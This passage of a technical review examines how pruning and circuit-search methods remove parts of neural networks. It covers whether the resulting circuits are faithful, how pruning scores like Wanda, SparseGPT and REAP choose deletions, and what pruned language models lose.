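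One task was to complete sentences like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then made the task nonsensical by replacing the answer "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these words a probability of about 95%. The real task was only somewhat easier, needing about 10 nodes for a similar loss. A language model wouldn't normally complete sentences with the nonsense answers, so the circuit that produces them can't explain anything the model normally does.

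Choosing what to delete is evidently a kind of training. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and a gradient-guided search can find a set that performs a new task. Drori points to earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. This differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that learn well on their own, though a commenter equated the two. As a reply pointed out, those subnetworks still have their weights trained, whereas the masked networks kept their random weights.

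Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. One pronoun circuit included an attention head that, in the intact model, attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, but it didn't show how the head attends to the name in the intact model.

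Some nodes also changed their role. One was negative on female names in the pruned model, but positive on male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on the sentence type. A label based on a node's behaviour in the pruned model can therefore be wrong for the original.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, choosing the pronoun that fits the first name works as well as choosing the opposite of the one that fits the second. When both names have the same gender, only fitting the pronoun to the first name works. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 with opposite genders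 and 0.81 with the same gender, so it must have been using something like the first name's gender to choose the pronoun.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On same-gender sentences, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, which means they used the second rule, while others did well. Runs on the same model thus produced circuits whose outputs agreed on the sentences used to find them but disagreed completely on slightly different ones.

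The shrinking normalisation divisor reduces the effect of removing a single head, and it can also help a small circuit succeed. If a circuit keeps only one of ten equally helpful nodes but the divisor falls to a tenth, the logit difference stays the same. Drori found that the vector before the final normalisation was shorter in the pruned models. Holding the divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It also helped them generalise to same-gender sentences in a model with a residual stream 3,072 wide, but made them generalise worse in one 1,024 wide, so freezing the divisors is not enough to make a circuit faithful.

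It is uncertain how far these results apply to the original circuits. Gao and colleagues mostly used eight-layer models and Python code, and they fixed removed nodes at their averages. Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Drori's failures show that small size, low loss and a plausible interpretation, even together, are not evidence of faithfulness. Given the differences between the studies, they do not show that the published circuits are wrong. Drori also applies the conclusion only to the search method, not to weight-sparse training.

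Drori also tried a simple measure of faithfulness, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that appear in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had activations that were hard to interpret, and they may have acted much like constants, serving only to keep later layers in their usual range. Whether an explanation should include such nodes is debatable. Pruning for deployment has to preserve or replace them either way, as the massive activations in LLaMA2 show.

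Another commenter had seen similar failures with a different method, parameter decomposition, and suspected that the search discards important nodes when the effects of removing them cancel out. The commenter suggested removing random subsets of the unwanted nodes rather than all of them at once, or better, the subsets whose removal does the most harm.

### Does ordinary pruning make a model simpler?

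Pruning a finished model also leaves most of its weights at zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes the model easier to explain as a result, using DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mainly with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the size of its input, and then recovered some of the lost accuracy through further training. As a control, the unpruned model received the same further training.

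For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that reproduces the model's decision whether an image belongs to that class. The search adopts learned masks and mean ablation from Gao and colleagues, with three changes, the first two of which address problems that Drori raised:

- The target is the model's own decision, including its mistakes, so a circuit gains nothing from correcting the model.
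- Each normalisation divides by at least as large a number as in the intact model, so removing nodes cannot amplify the rest.
- The comparison uses circuits that match their own models equally well, because a less accurate circuit can be smaller.

The modularity measure in the table shows how much more cleanly the MLP weights split into separate groups than shuffled weights would.

| Model | Modularity | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Accuracy kept after mean-ablating a random 10% of nodes |
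|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 76% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% | 50% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% | 2% |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger. In a separate comparison, further training without pruning also enlarged them by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original ones, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere, and they made up at least as large a share of the weights that were left.

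The last column shows that pruned models tolerate mean ablation much less well, which complicates the comparison because their circuits may need extra nodes just to offset the damage from the test. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their values on other images, circuits in one of the 70% models remained larger than the original ones, but the difference disappeared in a 90% model. None of the settings tried clearly reduced circuit size. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise the computation around few connections, while pruning after training removes weights from a computation that is already organised differently. Testing this would require training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

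Zhang also tested whether each class's circuit contains what the model needs to recognize that class. After pruning 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang restored the removed weights in one class's original circuit, a few percent of the weights in the model's blocks. This reversed 93% of the damage to the classes, measured by the log probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%. For American alligators, the most damaged class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the circuit was restored.

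Circuit weights reversed 95% of the damage, while the same number of weights chosen by the best of five per-class importance scores reversed 65%. Classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy in the models pruned to 90%, with a rank correlation of about 0.4.

This is good evidence that a careful circuit search can locate what pruning should protect, at least in an image model. But the circuits are far too large to read as explanations, since 15% of the nodes is about 11,000. Restoring useful weights also does not prove that the circuit alone computes the answer as the intact model does.

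### Splitting weights into removable pieces

All these searches use units that the model's design provides, such as neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the company Goodfire, lets training find the units, and tests them with many combinations of deletions instead of one. The method takes a finished model and writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

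W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which the paper calls a subcomponent. It reduces the input x to one number, v·x, and outputs that number times u. For example, if v is (1, 1), u is (0, 2) and x is (3, 1), the number is 4 and the output is (0, 8). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, and one extra term holds the difference between the original matrix and their sum.

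A second network then predicts how much each piece matters at each position in a text. This prediction is the piece's causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. A piece must stay if g is 1, and if g is 0, it should be possible to remove all or part of it without changing the output.

To test the predictions, training multiplies each piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

Here r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1, and if g is 0, the mask can take any value. Training aims to keep the KL divergence from the original model small for every r while making the importances as low as possible. A further penalty on pieces that are important very often encourages the method to separate unrelated functions that share a piece.

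Nobody can test every choice of r, so the method samples some values at random and finds others with an adversarial search, which uses gradients to find the values that change the output most. The paper reports that without this search, training produced pieces that looked fine under random removal, but some combinations of removals made the model worse than random guessing.

Testing many combinations of removed components rules out explanations that pass only when all the supposedly unimportant components are removed together. If two components add +5 and −5 to a logit, for example, an ordinary circuit search can drop both because their effects cancel. Under this test both count as important, because some combinations remove only one of them.

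Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which someone could invent a separate piece for every text in a data set, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Each piece would work perfectly with all the others removed, but the set would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. The lookup table fails as soon as some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces remain active, because they interfere. In practice, the method does seem to avoid inventing pieces. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

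### How well the pieces stand up to removal

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position, 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces active. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

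| Active pieces | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the extra term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All pieces, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces together reproduce the original weights well. The small rise in loss understates how much the 205 important ones leave out. A loss of 2.94 means perplexity is 26% higher than in the original model, and the original model took almost nine-tenths of its training to make up that difference.

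These results do not show that 98% of this model could be deleted, because a piece that is unimportant at one word may be essential at the next. The method helps to explain a model but does not compress it. The live pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, compared with about 28 million in the model outside its embedding. The network that predicts their importance has roughly 540 million parameters, going by the dimensions in the paper, which makes it about eight times as large as the whole model.

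In the adversarial tests, removing certain combinations of unimportant pieces badly damaged the model. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It reached 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The last two values exceed that, so some removals make the model confidently wrong. Such combinations may be extremely rare, since random removals did little harm, but "unimportant" here cannot mean that every combination is safe to remove.

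Even limited adversarial testing changes what a circuit looks like. Given "The princess lost", the original model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces behind this prediction twice, once with adversarial removal and once by simply switching off the pieces that the search had marked as unimportant:

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest switched off | Probability under adversarial removal |
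|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial removal | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. Together they also give the right answer for "The lady lost". But they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small circuit leaves out the pieces that deal with competing predictions. When the adversarial search switches some of the other pieces back on, those predictions overtake "her". The 150-piece circuit is much more robust, but its probability still falls below the original 0.586, so it is incomplete too.

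In a second example, the simple test was badly misleading. After "< u , v", the full model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second-layer attention outputs that the search had linked to this prediction cut the probability to 0.015. When the circuit was tested by switching off everything else, the same removal left the probability at almost exactly 1. In the adversarial test it was 0.021, close to the full model's result.

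The researchers also edited the model by changing one piece, which is active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the vector it writes with one that raises the logit for "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is some evidence that the piece has the same role in the intact model as in the explanation. However, the researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better result with fewer side effects.

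### Why complete robustness may be too much to ask

Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the pieces more robust, but they argue against requiring every possible combination to be harmless, because a network may contain more circuits than neurons. Most of these circuits are inactive on any one text, but each still adds a little noise because it shares neurons with the active ones.

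Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each randomly add +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. The total is typically about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. An adversarial search could remove all the circuits with negative noise and keep the roughly 500 with positive noise, for a total of about 5. The output would change completely, even though none of these circuits contributes usefully to the computation. A strict test would count all 1,000 as important, and the explanation would be too long to be useful.

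The adversarial search in the evaluation must use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. This makes it harder to exploit noise peculiar to one text, though the search can still exploit faults that affect many. The divergence still reached 25.3, which suggests that noise on individual texts is not the whole problem.

The researchers do not know how much robustness is enough. They propose to judge it by the removals someone might actually want to make and the texts on which the altered model has to work. For example, erasing a model's knowledge of biology would mean removing the relevant pieces everywhere, and that set is very unlikely to align the noise by chance on an unrelated text.

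Permanent pruning is less demanding than the adversarial test in one respect, because only one combination of deletions has to be harmless. But that combination has to be harmless at every position in every text the model will process, while causal importance describes one position at a time. To use causal importance for pruning, one would have to find pieces whose importance stays near zero across all the texts that matter, then test the model with exactly those pieces removed.

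## How does pruning choose what to delete, and how much can go?

Nobody can test billions of weights one at a time, so most pruning methods estimate importance with a score that is quick to compute from the weights and a small sample of text, called the calibration set. Some recent methods instead measure effects on the output, at least for larger units such as attention heads.

How much of a model can be pruned depends heavily on the unit being removed and on whether the model is trained afterward. In one experiment, removing half of a model's weights raised its perplexity by only 22%, while in another, removing about 1% of a model's weights halved its accuracy.

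### From the size of a weight to its effect

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. It needs no calibration text, but a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Wanda, a method from 2023, therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over the calibration text. A weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 20 scores 2, and a weight of 1.0 with an input norm of 0.5 scores 0.5. Wanda would therefore delete the 1.0 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight.

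Wanda's score for a weight is the exact size of the change in the matrix's output when only that weight is deleted. Each output is a sum of weights times inputs, so deleting the weight w changes one output by w·x at every token, where x is the input that w multiplies. Summing the squares of these changes over all tokens and taking the square root gives the score, |w| times the norm of x. The score ignores how the changes from several deletions combine.

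SparseGPT, also from 2023, takes these combinations into account and adjusts the weights that remain. Suppose that two inputs are nearly always equal and have weights of 1 and 2. Deleting the first weight lowers the output by a third, but raising the second weight to 3 restores it almost exactly. As Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, explain, SparseGPT scores a weight w by

w² / (H⁻¹)ₖₖ

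Each entry of H is the product of two inputs, summed over the calibration tokens, and k is the position of the input that the weight multiplies. The score is the squared error that remains after adjusting the other weights to minimize it. The idea comes from Hassibi and Stork's 1992 method, but SparseGPT works on one weight matrix at a time, which keeps H to about 17 million entries for 4,096 inputs.

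Both methods are designed to preserve the output of each weight matrix and don't use the logits. A small change in one layer can still alter the model's answer, and errors build up over many layers. Causal scores measure how removing a component changes the final output, but they need a separate run for each component, so researchers mostly use them for heads, blocks and layers. As a compromise, Taylor-type gradient scores estimate the effect of removal for every weight at once.

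### How many single weights can go?

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several pruning methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives perplexity on WikiText after each method deleted 70, 80 or 90% of the weights. The unpruned model's perplexity is 5.47.

| Method | 70% | 80% | 90% | GPU-hours for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 | under 0.01 |
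| Wanda | 77.1 | 2,226 | 6,477 | 0.01 |
| SparseGPT | 27.8 | 119 | 1,369 | 0.06 |
| ALPS | 18.9 | 48.2 | 232 | 0.92 |
| ELSA | 12.4 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 3.24 |
| ETAPS | 11.0 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 1.66 |

ALPS solves the same kind of problem as SparseGPT more thoroughly. ELSA trains the weights while learning which ones to delete. ETAPS, the researchers' own method, deletes weights in up to 32 steps and trains a small part of the model after each step. In LLaMA-2-7B, it adjusts at most 80 million of the 6.5 billion prunable weights at a time. ETAPS scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its gradient, which it collects during the same training.

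With 90% of its weights deleted, the model lost most of its ability, even though its perplexity of 21 was far better than 6,477. Its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 60.2% to 38.8%, where random guessing would give about 36%. With 70% deleted, accuracy was 49.2%, so the model kept roughly half of its lead over guessing. Deleting half of the weights raised perplexity to 6.66.

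The comparison with Wanda and SparseGPT is also unequal. ELSA and ETAPS trained on about 67 million tokens, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT used only 128 calibration sequences and no training. When a model was pruned to 90% sparsity with Wanda, training all the remaining weights lowered its perplexity from 6,477 to 31.3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the remaining weights. The choice of which weights to keep still matters, since a lighter form of training reached a perplexity of 38.7 when it started from Wanda's choice and 30.7 when it started from SparseGPT's.

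Control runs within ETAPS separate these influences. Without any training of the remaining weights, perplexity at 90% was 463. With training but only a single pruning step, it was 34.2, and four steps were enough to bring it down to 22.0. The researchers then varied the score and kept everything else the same:

| Score in ETAPS | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × average size of gradient | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |
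| Weight only | 6.71 | 12.06 | 32.64 |
| Weight × size of average gradient | 9.31 | 17.55 | 33.22 |

At 50%, plain magnitude did almost as well as the gradient-based score, because training could repair the damage from a poorer choice. The two scores diverged only when pruning left little of the model to repair that damage. The score in the last row averages gradients before taking their size, so positive and negative values can cancel. Molchanov and colleagues had pointed out this problem for image networks. Each figure comes from a single run.

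Smaller models seem to tolerate less pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Llama 3.2-1B without retraining it after pruning. Deleting 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9, and deleting half raised it to 53.1. Deleting half with magnitude pruning raised it to 2,583. Magnitude pruning probably does so badly because it ignores input sizes, which vary enormously inside a language model, as massive activations show.

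### Whole attention heads

Mishra traces the removal of whole attention heads from transformers to two 2019 studies, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, which reported that some heads matter far more than others. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They zeroed each head's output and scored the head by how much the loss on reasoning problems rose. Fewer than 20% of the heads had high scores. In Llama-3 these were mostly in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the model, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero.

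The other 80% cannot necessarily be deleted. In Mishra's maths tests, deleting only 12 to 15% of the heads halved accuracy, and most of the decline came suddenly. When accuracy had halved, more than 97% of the answers still had the right format, so the models had lost the ability to solve the problems, not just the ability to present a solution.

In the smaller distilled model, those 12% were 40 heads. Heads in this design share their key and value weights, so each deletion removed only query and output weights, about 390,000 of them. Deleting all 40 heads removed about 1% of the model's 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentage of heads deleted is a poor measure of how much memory pruning saves.

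The effect of pruning attention heads depends heavily on which heads are removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing heads at random raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82, while removing heads that a test on the same text had marked as redundant largely preserved performance on that text.

### Whole layers

Layers are few enough to test individually, but ShortGPT (2024), the best-known method, instead compares the residual stream before and after each layer. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) gives ShortGPT's score as one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, averaged over the calibration set. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues (2024) also used similarity, but removed a run of consecutive layers.

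A layer can have a tiny score and still matter. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.995 and the score is 0.005, but the new value may still determine which of two answers the model gives. If the layer adds (10, 0) instead, it doubles the vector's length but scores exactly zero, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. *PCC* (2026) raises this problem with length and reports that pruning by similarity tends to select neighbouring layers, while pruning by perplexity selects layers scattered through the model.

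In *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026) tested four ways of choosing which layers to delete on nine models. The table shows perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B on web text, where the full model has a perplexity of 7.26. The three columns correspond to deleting 4, 10 and 16 of the model's 32 layers, after rounding up.

| Method | How it ranks layers | 10% | 30% | 50% |
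|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | Similarity of input and output | 10.3 | 27.9 | 1,326 |
| Shortened LLaMA | Rise in perplexity, measured once | 9.4 | 32.5 | 156 |
| SLEB | Rise in loss, remeasured after each deletion | 9.3 | 17.4 | 86.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Change in the largest logits, remeasured after each deletion | 9.1 | 15.3 | 41.2 |

At 30% pruning, measuring each layer's effect once did slightly worse than the similarity score. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, so SLEB's large improvement over Shortened LLaMA probably comes from remeasuring, which should help if layers can compensate for each other.

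The last method also rescales the outputs of later layers so that their mean and spread match those of the full model. Without this correction, its perplexity at 50% pruning was 59.5, still better than SLEB's. A short round of fine-tuning narrowed the gap between SLEB's model and the corrected one from twofold to 8%, with perplexities of 20.2 and 18.8.

The four methods had similar accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 71.1% before pruning, between 64.7 and 65.9% with 10% of the layers removed, and between 53.8 and 55.4% with 30% removed. With 50% removed, it was between 40.7 and 45.8%, compared with 35% for guessing. On LLaMA-2-7B with 10% removed, ShortGPT had the best accuracy of the four despite having the worst perplexity.

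Accuracy usually drops sooner on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) revisited an experiment by Gromov and colleagues, which had suggested that such tasks need all layers. It ranked layers by how much removing them reduced accuracy on the task's own training examples. Accuracy then stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed. But this ranking is specific to one task, and the paper's general-purpose version was sensitive to the choice of calibration data.

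### Experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a more natural unit to delete, the expert. Only a few experts run on each token, so a model could do without some of them if the others cover the same inputs. REAP, first released in 2025, scores an expert by the size of its output times the weight the router gives it, averaged over the calibration tokens routed to that expert. A rarely used expert can therefore score high. But an expert that receives no calibration tokens scores zero and is deleted first, according to *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). In the four models in that study, deleting 25% of the experts removed 22 to 24% of all parameters.

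REAP ignores what the remaining experts would produce in a deleted expert's place. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a layer that averages three experts. If their outputs are 8, 3 and 10, the average is 7, and deleting the 3 does the most damage, moving the average to 9. If the outputs are 8, 3 and −10, the average is 0.33, and deleting the 3 does the least damage. The output sizes and the router's weights are the same in both cases, so any score based only on those would also be the same.

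Song and Zheng therefore compute how much the layer's output would change if an expert were removed and the router picked another in its place. This requires only forward passes through the model. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and other skills.

| Score | GLM-4.7-Flash, 25% of experts deleted | 50% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 25% of experts deleted | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
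| Number of tokens routed to the expert | 40.4 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| Output size | 42.6 | 35.0 | 59.5 | 52.4 |
| REAP | 42.4 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| RAZOR | 44.5 | 40.1 | 62.1 | 58.7 |

The unpruned models scored 44.8 and 61.6, so RAZOR lost almost nothing at 25% pruning. Removing the experts that the router uses least often was much riskier. At 50% pruning, this method reduced GLM-4.7-Flash's score on competition mathematics from 31.7 to 0, while the model pruned with RAZOR scored 30.8. The score RAZOR uses to choose deletions is exact only for a single deletion with the layer's input held fixed, and the researchers warn that several deletions can reinforce or cancel each other.

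The choice of pruning score also made a large difference in one test in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). The full model scored 97.9%. With 32 experts left per layer, it scored 1.4% after random deletion, 26.5% after pruning by routing frequency, 75.9% with REAP, and 86.9% with the best version of the paper's own method.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found that REAP, which deletes experts, usually did better than a method that merges similar experts to reach the same model size. Deletion leaves the surviving experts intact, whereas merging replaces them with averages. With 25% of its experts deleted by REAP, Qwen3-30B lost almost no performance except on tasks that required longer written output. At 50%, its score on writing email templates fell by 25 points.

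Mixture-of-experts models seem to tolerate more pruning than dense ones, which use all their weights on every token. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned four models and then fine-tuned them to control household devices. The dense models tolerated only a little pruning before their performance fell sharply, while the mixture-of-experts models could lose substantially more.

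### Do measured effects choose better?

Sheth and colleagues tried using their causal head scores to prune individual weights. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), rescales the head scores to between 1 and 10, multiplies each weight's size by its head's score, and deletes the weights with the smallest products. The table below compares CAP with Wanda on Llama-3-8B. The first three rows give accuracy in percent.

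| Test | Unpruned | Wanda, 10% | CAP, 10% | Wanda, 20% | CAP, 20% | Wanda, 50% | CAP, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 79.5 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 69.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 70.8 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| WikiText perplexity | 6.23 | 8.37 | 8.44 | 8.70 | 9.57 | 55.6 | 428.2 |

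Including Mistral-7B, CAP had higher accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons at 10 and 20% pruning, though most differences on Mistral were around a point or less. Wanda had lower perplexity every time. At 50%, CAP did better on all three tests with Mistral but collapsed on Llama-3.

The accuracies look unreliable. Wanda's score on GSM8K rose by 12.6 points when it deleted twice as many weights, and an accuracy of 6.9% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance. Scoring uses only the last line of each answer, so some of these differences probably reflect whether the model formatted that line correctly.

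CAP also scores MLP weights only indirectly, by giving each one the average score of the attention heads in its layer, yet MLPs hold about four-fifths of the weights in each layer of Llama-3-8B. Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse at 50% to this. They did not test magnitude pruning without the head scores, which would have shown how much those scores contribute.

The evidence is stronger for whole blocks. Nair and colleagues compared CausalGate, which learns to rank blocks from the effects of removing them one at a time, with AdaSkip, which uses the similarity between each block's input and output. When 10% of TinyLlama's blocks were removed, perplexity was 18.5 for CausalGate and 40.4 for AdaSkip. At 20%, it was 67 for CausalGate and 1,816 for AdaSkip. At 10%, CausalGate scored 11 points higher on a test of physical common sense, but both methods scored 41.0% on HellaSwag, a test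 of choosing sensible endings. At 5%, another learned method, GateSkip, had lower perplexity than CausalGate on WikiText but higher perplexity on web text.

At equal pruning levels, the measured effect of removing a block or head is usually a better guide to whether it can go than similarity or size. For layers, measured effects also beat similarity if one remeasures after each deletion. Nobody has shown the same for single weights, because there are too many to test each one. Similarity and size scores also take much less compute, and training after pruning can remove much of the difference between the methods.

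### Choosing the text for calibration

Improving the calibration set can help as much as changing the score. Methods such as Wanda usually calibrate on ordinary web text, which poorly represents what a reasoning model does when it writes a long solution. Earlier researchers therefore calibrated on solutions the model had written itself, and Nguyen and colleagues added information about which solutions were correct.

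One pruning study had the model attempt each maths problem 16 times and took one correct and one incorrect solution from each problem that produced both. To find the important sentences, it blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the KL divergence this caused in later predictions. The calibration then gives more weight to tokens in important sentences of correct solutions and less to tokens in important sentences of incorrect ones.

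The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after Wanda deleted half the weights. The models are distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

| Calibration text | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 80.2% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Web text | 37.8% | 30.0% | 77.2% |
| The model's own solutions | 39.2% | 43.0% | 74.4% |
| Own solutions, filtered by difficulty and length | 48.8% | 65.6% | 85.0% |
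| Correct and incorrect pairs, weighted | 52.4% | 71.6% | 85.2% |

Better text more than doubled the 7B model's accuracy without any change to Wanda. The selection of problems and solutions may explain most of the gain, with the causal weighting adding little. The importance scores in each solution add up to one, so in a solution of 100 sentences the average token's weight is 1.02 if the solution is correct and 0.995 if it is not. The weighting therefore changes very little unless a few sentences have nearly all the importance. Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed stable when they varied the weighting's strength.

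### Why deleted weights need not save time

A weight of zero still takes up memory and gets multiplied unless the software stores the matrix in a format that leaves out the zeros. That format must record where the remaining weights are. If each weight takes 16 bits and a map uses one more bit per position, deleting half of the weights reduces the average to 9 bits, and deleting 90% reduces it to 2.6. Scattered weights are also slower to fetch and multiply than a solid block. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite a test in which a 90% sparse LLaMA-2-7B, running on specialised software, needed 4.6 times less memory but was only 2.5 times as fast.

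Some Nvidia chips can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This pattern restricts which weights a method can delete. With ETAPS, perplexity was 7.50 under this restriction, compared with 6.66 when the method could delete any half of the weights.

Deleting whole layers saves time on any hardware because the remaining model has fewer steps. Hu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.13, 1.42 and 1.61 times for LLaMA-2-7B with 10, 30 and 50% of its layers removed. *SimDiff* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 1.49 times for LLaMA3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed. Removing experts reduces memory use, but computation stays about the same because the model still runs the same number of experts on each token.

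A pruned reasoning model can even take longer than the original, because it writes more. Nguyen and colleagues used SparseGPT to delete half of a 1.5B model's weights. The pruned model wrote an average of 19,714 tokens per MATH500 problem after calibration on web text and 8,101 after their own calibration, compared with 4,072 for the unpruned model. After the web-text calibration, 52% of the pruned model's answers ran to about the maximum length, which suggests that it often failed to stop. The 7B model took 8.5 minutes to finish the whole test before pruning. After half of its weights were deleted with Wanda, it took 49 minutes with the best calibration and 102 with web text.

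### Why compression methods interact

Developers often combine pruning with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or follow it with distillation. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, tested whether the losses from pruning and quantization simply add up, using

interaction = combined − pruned − quantized + original

where each term is a test score. If pruning alone lowers a score from 60 to 55 and quantization alone lowers it to 57, adding the losses predicts 52. A combined score of 40 would be an interaction of −12.

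On Falcon3-1B, the combination scored 16 to 20 points lower than predicted on maths and general knowledge. Several combinations reduced maths accuracy to zero. This is probably because the rest of the network can compensate for a limited error from either source, but not for both at once. Removing two components that can each do the other's job has a similar effect.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the combined models scored higher than predicted, by about 7 points on Falcon3-1B and 12 to 14 on Llama 3.2-1B. Bouriel suggests that moderate compression may help where factual reliability matters. But scores could also rise if compression erased the misconceptions a model had learned or made its answers almost random, so the gain is weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

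The interactions were largest with 20 to 30% of the weights deleted and faded at 50%. Once pruning alone has reduced a score to near its minimum, quantization can't lower it much further, so the formula gives a value near zero even though the combined model has failed. A weaker interaction at 50% therefore doesn't mean that heavier pruning is safer to combine with quantization.

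## What can a pruned model lose without its test scores showing it?

A pruned model can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests but lack abilities that those tests rarely measure. The risk begins with the calibration set, before any pruning.

### What a calibration sample can rule out

Wanda and SparseGPT conventionally use 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens for calibration, or 262,144 tokens in all. Suppose that a model needs some behaviour once per million tokens, at positions independent of one another. The probability that the sample contains no such position is

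(1 − 1/1,000,000)^262,144 ≈ 0.77

So in about three out of four samples, the parts of the model that produce this behaviour are scored on text that doesn't involve it.

If the model never used a part on the sample, the same reasoning shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model uses that part less than about once per 87,000 tokens. A service that processes a billion tokens a day could still use it more than 11,000 times a day.

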